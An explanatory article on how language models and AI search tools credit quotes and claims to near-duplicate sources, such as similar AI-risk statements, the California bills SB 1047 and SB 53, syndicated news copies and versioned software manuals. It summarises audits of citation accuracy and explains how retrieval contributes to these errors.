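# How language models confuse near-duplicate sources when attributing quotes and claims

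## What near-duplicate sources are and what a correct attribution must get right

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing to predict which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots and AI search services run on these models, and people often ask them who said something or where a fact comes from. The reply contains an attribution, which is a statement that particular words, a claim or a position come from a particular source. In some wrong attributions, the quote and the named document are both real, but the quote comes from a different document that closely resembles the named one.

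Near-duplicate sources are separate documents that share most of their wording, structure or subject but differ in details such as date, version, signatories or legal force. Source confusion means crediting a quote or claim to a near-duplicate of the document it came from.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot what the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, said about AI in October 2025. The chatbot replies that, in the institute's words, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The quotation is exact, but it comes from the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published in May 2023. The text the student wanted, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans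 at essentially all mental tasks. Several famous researchers signed both statements, so checking the names would seem to confirm the wrong attribution.

Inventing a source is a different error from confusing two similar ones, and it is easier to catch. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) separate references to documents that do not exist, which they consider relatively easy to spot, from citations that credit a claim in document *a* to document *b*. Early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search component, often produced the first kind, with broken links and made-up titles and authors. Source confusion is the subset of the second kind in which *a* and *b* look alike. A search for an invented title or quotation finds nothing, whereas in a case of source confusion the title and the quotation can both be found. To catch the error, a reader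 has to open the named document and notice that the words are missing, and even that fails if both documents contain the passage.

A model can swap at least five parts of an attribution: the speaker, the document, the version, the date, and the position the speaker took. The student's chatbot got the speaker, the document and the date wrong together, but a model can also get just one part wrong, such as the date of the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute gives 22 October 2025 in its newsletter, and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared the same day. But a sidebar on the web page of the institute's earlier open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), gives 22 September 2025. The institute's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin,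 2026), is dated 27 March 2026 and announces the launch as happening "today". A model that read only the press release would have good reason to put the statement in the wrong year.

Near-duplicates arise in several ways, and the details that tell them apart differ accordingly:

- Overlapping groups of people sign successive statements on the same subject.
- One text goes through versions, as research papers, software manuals and draft laws do.
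- Publishers reprint a text or keep copies of it in different states. The pause letter's web page shows 31,810 signatures, while a PDF that the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May 2023 shows 27,565. Each number is right for its copy.
- Legislators amend a bill, or bring a new one on the same matter after the first has failed.
- Authors fill in a template. Two California bills on AI both open as "an act to add" a chapter to Division 8 of the state's Business and Professions Code, and a reader has to look at the chapter and section numbers to see which is which.

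### Three statements on AI risk

The student's mistake is easier to understand with the three best-known public statements on AI risk side by side.

| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Statement on AI Risk | Statement on Superintelligence |
| Publisher | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
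| What the signatories ask for | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public buy-in |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |

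These three requests are different. The first concerns one activity for a limited time, and its signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. The second proposes no policy. The third sets two conditions instead of an end date. But the word "moratorium" has been used for both the first and the third. The signatories of the March letter wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories would not stop by themselves. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety used the word in its newsletter as a heading for the superintelligence statement, which it described as building on earlier open letters, including its own of 2023. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2025 text, said in the press release that it was neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense". Someone who remembers only that some experts wanted a moratorium on AI therefore can't tell which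 of the two texts is the source.

Dates need similar care. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, Bengio, who founded that Quebec research institute, signed the pause letter on 29 March 2023, a week after the date on the letter. Both dates are correct, so an attribution must specify whether it is dating the letter or his signature.

Hinton, whose research on neural networks earned him the nickname "godfather of AI", shows how a position gets swapped. He did not sign the pause letter, as Fortune (2023) reported, although he thought that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. A few days later, as Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, recounts, Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" while counting himself among those who saw an existential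 risk. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety. Before the month was out he had signed the extinction statement, and in October 2025 he signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. So an answer that has Hinton asking for a halt in the spring of 2023 is false, though every text needed to make it look plausible exists. His name on one warning tells us little about whether he supported the remedy in another. (The lists themselves are fairly reliable: the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* explains that the center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact.)

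The wording helps identify a source more than the names do, provided the quoted passage differs between the candidates. The prefaces to the two short statements both contain the phrase "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures who". An exact match with those thirteen words shows only that the source is one of the two documents, although most people would take a match that long as proof of origin. Without other evidence, choosing between the two is a guess with even odds, and reading the phrase more carefully will not improve them.

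The words after the shared phrase show which source is being quoted. The 2023 text refers to experts and public figures who "also take some of advanced AI's most severe risks ...", while the 2025 text refers to those who "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Each ending is a distinguishing passage, meaning text found in only one of a set of near-duplicates. The shared phrase rules out the March letter, but only a distinguishing passage can identify the source by itself.

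Whether a passage identifies its source depends on which other sources it could have come from. Of the three statements in the table, only the 2025 one contains the demand for "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". But the press release and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter both reprint that demand in full, so it can't distinguish either of them from the statement's own web page. Identifying the press release requires something found only there, such as its paragraph on a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. For many purposes the difference between a statement and a faithful reprint doesn't matter, but it does when the reprint carries a different date, as this one does.

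### Two California bills

Picking the wrong near-duplicate matters more with laws, because one text may be legally binding while the other may not be. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's best-known bills on frontier AI, the largest and most capable models. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 (Newsom, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He signed the second, SB 53, exactly one year later (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). "The AI safety bill that Newsom decided on 29 September" therefore describes both.

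The details below come from two documents. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), from the California Legislature, is the text that both houses passed. *SB 53* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, is an official analysis of the later bill from shortly before its signing.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
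| Outcome | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| Main test for a model | More than 10^26 computing operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 computing operations in training |
| Role of $500 million | Damage that makes certain harms "critical" | Yearly revenue above which a developer has extra duties |
| Damage threshold | $500 million | $1 billion |
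| Shutdown | Developers must be able to carry out a "full shutdown" | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; amendments removed a plan for audits from 2030 |

The two bills share much of their language. Both define artificial intelligence (SB 53 has "artificial intelligence model") as "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy", and the rest of the definition is identical. Both also provide for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". A quotation from either passage could therefore come from either bill. The phrase "full shutdown" appears in only one of the bills, so it is the phrase to check for when an answer claims to describe California law.

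The $500 million figure is more misleading than shared wording because it appears in both SB 1047 and SB 53 with different meanings. A model that has read about "the $500 million threshold" in one bill can attach it to the other, and a check that looks only for the number will miss the error. The $100 million figure is almost as misleading. It is a training cost in SB 1047, but it was the revenue threshold in an earlier draft of SB 53, before amendments raised that threshold to $500 million.

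Newsom's statements on the two bills also overlap. He wrote in the veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and his office repeated the claim when he signed SB 53, so a sentence quoting the governor on those companies could refer to either occasion. He objected in the veto that SB 1047 singled out the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, but he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". An answer that cites the veto to show that Newsom opposed all AI safety laws therefore misstates his position, even though it cites the right document.

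People also confuse near-duplicate sources. In a summary of SB 53 as signed, the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, put the fines at up to US$10 million for repeated violations. The committee's analysis, written eighteen days before the signing, lists an amendment that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The larger figure most likely came from an earlier draft. If so, the institute confused two versions of the same bill and attributed the draft's maximum penalty to the signed law.

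A short line at the top of a California bill shows whether it became law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a chapter number, 138, and a note of the governor's approval, while the passed text of SB 1047 has a blank space after the word "Chapter". A language model often has only a paragraph from later in the document, so it can't check that line.

### What the model has in front of it

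A documented example involves the manual for Node.js, a program for running JavaScript code outside a web browser. The manual gives many functions a stability level, so that programmers know what they can rely on. In *VersionRAG*, a paper on searching documents that exist in several versions, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) asked an ordinary AI question-answering system for the stability level of a function called assert.CallTracker in version 15.14.0. The system found closely similar passages from the manuals for versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2. The 16.20.2 manual lists the function as "deprecated", which tells programmers to stop using it, while the earlier manuals list it as experimental or stable. The system gave the wrong answer even though it had found the right passage. This is direct evidence of a model mixing up near-duplicates, although the researchers graded the answer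 and not a citation.

The system used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searched a document store and gave the passages it found to the model before answering. Software usually splits the documents in such a store into chunks, short pieces that it stores and retrieves separately. A chunk from the middle of a manual or a bill may contain neither the version number nor the date. For each chunk, the software also computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The search then picks the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This works well for finding the right subject but is poorly suited to choosing between near-duplicates, because two passages that differ by one digit or one date mean almost the same thing and so have almost the same embedding.

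The chunks that the search picks go into the model's context, which is all the text the model has available when it writes an answer, including the user's question and any instructions. Everything else the model can draw on is parametric memory, which is what it recalls from training. In the student's case, the search could have returned the wrong statement, or the model could have recalled the famous extinction sentence from training and attached the institute's name to it. The wrong answer would look the same either way, but the fixes differ, because better search doesn't help if the model doesn't use the text it retrieves.

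Two properties of citations, correctness and faithfulness, help to sort these cases. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. Developers usually test for this with an entailment check, in which a program, commonly a second model, judges whether one text supports another. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document is among those the search returned, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital may recall "Berlin" from training, then look for a document that mentions it and cite that one. If the document states that Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the model would have written the same thing without it. They call this post-rationalization.

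With near-duplicate sources, a citation can easily support a claim without being faithful, although Wallat and colleagues did not have such sources in mind. Suppose a model reads Newsom's veto message, reports that California has 32 of the 50 leading AI companies, and cites the press release on SB 53. The release supports the claim, so the citation passes an entailment check, but it is unfaithful because the model took the figure from the veto message.

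Even a faithful citation can mislead the user. A model could read the manual for Node.js 16.20.2, report from it that the function is deprecated, and cite that manual. The citation is correct and faithful, but the user, who asked about version 15.14.0, has been misinformed. Whether an entailment check catches this depends on how much of the claim it is given. Wallat and colleagues distinguish the words that carry a citation from the underlying claim. In their example, an answer about the world's biggest penguin, the word "tallest" stands for the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Similarly, "deprecated" stands for "deprecated in version 15.14.0", and "fines of up to $10 million" stands for "fines of up to $10 million under SB 53 as signed". An entailment check given only the short form will accept the wrong manual and the superseded draft.

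## What audits of AI citations have found

In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a passage from a news article. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar describe the test in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review that March. They took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of twenty news publishers, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article among the first three results.

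The AI tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed uncertainty in only 15 answers, and never declined to answer.

These totals mix different kinds of errors. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, so many of its errors were invented or broken URLs. DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source, which is closer to source confusion, but Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar don't report how many of those wrong sources resembled the right one.

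### Copies cited in place of the original

The test produced some direct evidence of source confusion. News publishers license their articles to other sites (syndication), and some sites copy articles without permission, so the same text appears on several pages under different publishers. Although the Texas Tribune had a partnership with Perplexity, Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten Tribune excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article.

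USA Today blocks the crawler that collects web pages for ChatGPT, so the Yahoo copy may have been the only version ChatGPT could read. That explanation fits the Tribune cases less well, because the Tribune was a partner.

Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) describes an earlier Tow Center test that asked ChatGPT alone to identify the sources of 200 quotations. ChatGPT gave partly or entirely wrong answers for 153 and reported only seven times that it couldn't find the source. When asked about a New York Times feature on an endangered whale species, it cited DMS Retail, a site that had plagiarized the whole article without naming the Times. For a quotation from MIT Tech Review, which allows ChatGPT's crawler, it cited Government Technology, a site that had syndicated the piece. Mat Honan, MIT Tech Review's editor in chief, said he had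 seen several assistants cite rewritten versions of a story instead of the original reporting.

An entailment check would accept these citations because only the publisher is wrong. The error hardly matters to many readers, but someone who went to DMS Retail would have found no reference to the newspaper that did the reporting.

The grading in the 2025 test hides such cases. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar checked whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and address, and marked an answer "partially incorrect" if it got some of these right and others wrong. A tool that named the right article would get that label whether it linked to a Yahoo copy or made up a link. They asked for the date but did not grade it, so a correct article with a wrong date could count as fully correct. The 2024 test did grade the date. The center published its data, so anyone could recode the answers.

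Each tool received each excerpt only once, and answers to the same query can vary. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT credited a Washington Post quotation to the New York Times, but when given the same query again, it named the Post and linked to the right article. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of how a tool handles any one excerpt, though an average over 200 excerpts is more stable.

### Wrong speakers, outlets and editions

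OpenAI objected that the 2024 test was "an atypical test of our product", and few people paste in a paragraph to ask who published it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC asked ordinary questions instead, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

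"News Integrity in AI Assistants", a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant issue in 45% of assistants' answers to news questions, and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini accounted for more than half of the sourcing problems, which appeared in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, so at least some of its sourcing problems were missing links rather than confusion between sources. Gemini also often credited a broadcaster by name while linking to someone else or to nothing. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed a claim to CBC News but linked to NPR. The wording of the questions may have encouraged this, since each one began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where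 possible.

Significant problems were less common in quotations than in sourcing as a whole. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with its accuracy, including invented or altered words and wrong speakers. In one answer, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economic affairs minister, actually said this, and the article ChatGPT cited attributed the words to her. ChatGPT had the correct document but named the wrong speaker, so the error did not come from confusing near-duplicate sources.

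A case involving Justin Trudeau is closer to source confusion. ChatGPT quoted him as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war", when he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the broadcaster's evaluator thought these reports probably led to the error. If so, ChatGPT presented journalists' summary of his speech as a quotation from it.

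Events that recur cause a similar problem. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 election, although the country had voted again the month before. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues, the second-highest share for any question. The broadcasters did not trace those errors to particular articles. But a news site covering an earthquake publishes a series of nearly identical stories with different death tolls, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants "often combine information from articles published at different times".

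The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), the companion to the study, catalogs errors, and two of its categories nearly describe source confusion. One covers answers that mix up separate editions of the same event, such as the British elections of 2017 and 2019. The other covers syndicated material credited to the wrong organization. In its example, Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" for articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies and marked as such. The toolkit gives examples for its categories but no counts.

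The BBC had run a smaller study half a year earlier, so its own answers can be roughly compared across the two. The share with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. Sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot and stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The first study used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones, so the improvement may be larger than these figures show.

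Sometimes an answer doesn't say who made a claim. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, almost all of them news articles and legal papers. They asked five questions, from very broad to very specific, of ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. One researcher coded all the answers, and Hagar and colleagues treat the rates as a rough guide.

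The tools mostly erred by stating attributed opinions as fact, and seldom made up facts or numbers. A senator's view from a hearing became an uncontested fact about TikTok, and the worries of a person quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertion. Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift". It differs from source confusion because the answer credits nobody, but once the speaker is omitted, the claim is easy to misattribute to whoever published it. In one example from the EBU study, Copilot credited "an analysis by ZDFheute" with the finding that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The finding came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London, and the German broadcaster had only reported it.

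### Research agents and search assistants

Journalists can read a few thousand answers. To cover more, researchers have a second model compare each claim with the page cited for it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, did this for deep research agents, which are systems that search the web many times over and write a long report with links. They ran 14 models on a set of 130 research questions, had a program pair each sentence with the link attached to it, and scored every pair in three ways:

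- *Link Works* checks whether the address opens. No model is involved.
- *Relevant Content* checks whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence. The judging model sees only the first 5,000 characters of the page.
- *Fact Check* asks whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A fact that the page contradicts, omits or leaves uncertain counts as a failure.

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked at least 94% of the time and the linked pages were relevant at least 80% of the time. Fact-check scores ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

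A citation to a near-duplicate that lacks the claim would count as relevant but not as factually accurate. Suppose an agent cites the *Statement on Superintelligence* for the sentence about mitigating the risk of extinction. The link works and the page is on the right topic, but the sentence isn't there. Relevance scores are higher than factual accuracy scores by 19 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.4, so such errors could be common. But exaggerated claims and facts recalled from training also contribute to this difference, and the scores don't distinguish them from near-duplicate errors.

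Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls an agent could make. A tool call is a single request to an outside program, such as a web search. The table gives the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
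| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper summarizes this as an average drop of about 42%, meaning percentage points. That average combines two very different results, a drop of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that more searching makes citations worse because a model with many passages to combine is more likely to misattribute facts or run them together across sources. If they are right, the decline is partly source confusion, but the experiment doesn't test this, because it didn't check whether a fact missing from the cited page appeared on another page the agent had read. The pairing program could also explain the decline. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no link of their own,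 so an agent that wrote longer passages between links would score worse even if it hadn't mixed up any sources.

In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues asked ten search-equipped models from five companies 11,200 real questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Their dataset, CITETRACE, has 761,495 citations for which they could retrieve the cited page. A judging model scored each citation on whether the page's purpose suited the question, whether that type of source was credible for the subject, and whether the citing sentence reflected the page's content.

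The purpose was wrong for 5.1% of citations and the type of source for 27.1%. In 30.6%, the sentence did not reflect the page, and the rate for single models ran from 12.3% to 44.9%. An answer with many citations is likely to contain at least one bad one, and between 71% and 96% of answers did, depending on the model. (The abstract describes the upper figure as a share of users, but it is a share of one model's answers.)

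None of these scores separates a near-duplicate from the right document. The credibility score depends on the subject and the kind of publication, so two versions of a research paper get the same score, as do two bills on a legislature's website. The fidelity score compares a sentence only with the page cited for it. Seo and colleagues report that most citations are either fully supported or "fully fabricated", with little in between, and conclude that models either base a claim on the source or ignore the source entirely. But a sentence that a model copied accurately from one page and credited to another would also count as fabricated. For example, all ten models reached the same conclusion on a question in the dataset about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations supported the claims. Perplexity's and Google's models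 cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of their citations did not support the claims. The models that cited the blogs may have got their answer from training or from a page they did not cite.

The study also compared models that share a search system. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, misrepresented its sources in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary model. The share of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points. Reasoning seems to have helped the model represent its sources accurately, but not find more suitable ones.

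### Pointing to the exact passage

Web citations usually lead to a whole page. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter task, in which a model reads PDF files and has to draw a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supports its answer. The benchmark has 1,897 questions on 711 documents in English and Chinese, averaging 41 pages each. Ma and colleagues tested 20 models on it.

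A model scores one point on a question if it meets both parts of a rule, and zero otherwise:

Answer ≥ 4 and (Relevance ≥ 4 or Recall ≥ 0.6)

A judging model grades both the answer and the relevance of the cited evidence from 0 to 5. Recall is the share of essential passages that the model's boxes matched. A box matches a passage if it overlaps the passage's own box by at least half of their combined area. A correct answer with a wrong citation receives no credit.

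Under the strict rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 76.0 out of 100. GPT-5.4 gave slightly better answers, averaging 87.1, but scored only 59.0 under that rule. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, averaged 72.3 for its answers and scored 22.5. Ma and colleagues attribute little of this to slightly misplaced boxes, which made up 1–5% of failures, while wrong pages and wrong passages together made up 35–52%. The distinction between misplaced boxes and wrong sources may be less clear for the weaker models. In the paper's example, some of Qwen's boxes contained blank or incomplete areas of the page, which looks more like trouble with coordinates than misidentifying the source. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports that Gemini 3 models found the right page in over 87% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in just under 58%.

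About a quarter of the questions come with several related documents, only one of which contains the answer. These questions are the closest any of the audits comes to testing near-duplicates, and the results are mixed. Compared with questions about a single document, the strict score fell from 51.9 to 33.5 for Seed2.0-Pro and from 61.7 to 56.9 for GPT-5.4, but rose from 76.0 to 79.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two groups contain different questions, so the differences may have nothing to do with the extra documents. In a fairer comparison, which kept the same questions but removed the extra documents, the answers of four Qwen models improved by 5.0 to 13.4 points. This evidence is indirect because it concerns answers, not citations, and because removing documents also leaves the model with less to read.

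Ma and colleagues probably excluded many true near-duplicates when they built the benchmark. To find the essential passages, they hid each piece of evidence in turn and checked whether a model could still answer. They dropped every question that had no essential passage. If the evidence for a question contained the same fact twice, hiding one copy would change nothing, so the question could be dropped. The relevance half of the rule also gives credit for any passage that supports the answer, in any document. That is sensible for most purposes, but a model that cites the wrong one of two documents with the same passage can still get full marks.

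A follow-up, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), reports the fraction of correct answers that lack appropriate evidence, which is a cleaner measure than the difference between two scores. But it uses only the questions about single documents, so a model has no wrong document to cite.

### Legal research tools

After several lawyers submitted briefs citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, publishers of legal databases advertised tools that search real case law before answering. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools with more than 200 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The study tested 2024 products and used GPT-4 as the general-purpose model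 for comparison, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

That study's definition of a hallucination has lasted better. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. An answer can link to a real case and still meet the second criterion, so a promise that every linked case exists offers less protection than it seems to. In one example, Westlaw's tool cited the real Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure for a statement about deadlines, but the paragraph it cited does not exist.

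In another example, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from the Supreme Court's decision in *Casey*, which the court had overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. The two decisions address the same constitutional question but differ in legal force, so a tool can describe *Casey* accurately and still make this error by treating it as current law. Magesh and colleagues found this answer before the main test and left it out of their rates. They noted that the applicable rule depends on the place and date, which a search based on text similarity can miss.

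### How common is source confusion?

None of these audits reports how often models confuse sources. The table shows how each audit would treat a citation to a near-duplicate of the right document. The result depends on whether the near-duplicate also contains the claim.

| Audit | Near-duplicate lacks the claim | Near-duplicate contains the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Wrong, like any other wrong article | Partly wrong, like a broken link to the right article |
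| EBU | Sourcing problem, like an unrelated page | Toolkit has categories for syndicated copies and for editions of an event, without counts |
| Hagar and colleagues | No separate category | No separate category |
| Onweller and colleagues | Relevant, but fails the fact check | Passes all three checks |
| Seo and colleagues | Fails on fidelity, like an invented claim | Passes on fidelity |
| Ma and colleagues | Zero | Can get full credit |
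| Magesh and colleagues | Hallucination | Passes, unless the law has changed |

The audits show that source confusion happens in products that people use. The clearest cases are the copied news articles that turned up in ChatGPT and in the free and paid versions of Perplexity. The only counts are three excerpts out of ten and one out of ten, both for the Texas Tribune. The Tow Center chose the Tribune as an illustration, so these counts don't show how common the problem is for other publishers.

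The overall error rates set neither an upper nor a lower limit on source confusion. Source confusion could affect more than the 30.6% of citations that misrepresent their source, because when two documents share a passage, a citation to the wrong one usually passes and isn't counted as an error, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The rates don't set a lower limit because unrelated pages and invented claims could in principle account for all of the failures.

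Even an exact count of mix-ups would depend on the questions asked. News agencies distribute the same report to hundreds of outlets, so a test built on news excerpts gives a model many chances to cite a copy. Most Stack Exchange questions probably offer fewer. Bills and software manuals have few copies but many versions, and confusing two versions changes what the reader is told as well as who gets the credit.

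## How search returns the wrong version or the wrong document

The audits graded finished answers, so any step could have caused a wrong citation. Search is the first step to check, because a model that receives only the wrong near-duplicate will cite the wrong source even if it accurately reports what it read.

### From document to ranked list

Most RAG systems find text the way *LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Houir Alami, 2024) describes for legal documents. An embedding model, trained for this one task, computes embeddings of the chunks and the question, and the system passes the *k* closest chunks to the language model, where *k* is a number the developer chooses. Some systems also rerank, which means that a slower model reads the question together with each of the top chunks and reorders them.

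A chunk can lose the information that identifies its source before search begins, when software cuts it out of its document. A contract typically names the parties at the top and then calls them "the Recipient" or "the Disclosing Party". Software that cuts the contract into 500-character pieces produces one chunk with the names and many without them. For example, a company called Evelozcity protected its vehicle prototypes with a non-disclosure agreement, which obliges one side to keep the other's information secret. One clause exempts information that "is independently developed by or for the Recipient". Those words don't identify Evelozcity, and other companies' agreements contain similar clauses.

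Search can also return the wrong section of a law. In *StrucChunk*, Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026) mention that sections 27 and 89/1 of Thailand's Revenue Code both govern charges for late payment. The sections belong to different chapters and impose obligations of different scope, but a chunk with only the text of one could be mistaken for the other.

The usual score for ranking chunks is cosine similarity. For a question embedding *q* and a chunk embedding *x*, each a list of *n* numbers, it is

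cos(q, x) = (q₁x₁ + … + qₙxₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(x₁² + … + xₙ²))

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.

A version number may barely change a text's embedding. In an invented example, each embedding has only three numbers. The first is how much the text is about a certain software function, the second is how much it is about one of that function's settings, and the third is 1 for version 2.0 and −1 for version 2.1. A question about the setting in version 2.0 has the embedding (7, 7, 1).

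| Chunk | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | (9, 5, 1) | 0.962 |
| Version 2.1, otherwise identical | (9, 5, −1) | 0.942 |
| Version 2.1, with more about the setting | (7, 7, −1) | 0.980 |

The third chunk ranks first even though it comes from the wrong version, because adding detail about the setting moves the score by almost 0.04, while changing the version moves it by only 0.02.

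Huwiler and colleagues tested a standard RAG system on the manual for PyTorch, a library for building AI models. They asked for the default value of the "bias" setting of torch.nn.Transformer in version 2.0. That setting was added in version 2.1, where its default is True, so the correct answer was that it didn't exist yet. The system ranked the 2.0 page last of seven and gave the highest scores to the pages for 2.1 to 2.5. A page that never mentions a setting will look less relevant to a question about it than a page that does, so similarity search is especially bad at finding evidence that something is absent.

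### The right kind of clause from the wrong contract

*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often search picks the wrong document. Its measure, document-level retrieval mismatch, is the proportion of the top *k* chunks that do not come from the document containing the correct passage. If a system returns eight chunks and six are from other documents, the mismatch is 75%. The measure gives direct evidence that search confuses similar documents, but it does not cover what a model then cites.

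The test questions came from the LegalBench-RAG benchmark, and each one names an agreement and then asks about its terms. One begins "Consider Evelozcity's Non-Disclosure Agreement" and asks whether the receiving party may independently develop similar information. Only the name identifies the agreement, because the questions derive from Koreeda and Manning's *ContractNLI* (2021), a dataset that tests the same statements against every agreement in it. For the Evelozcity question, a standard RAG system returned the heading of an agreement from another company, ROI Corporation.

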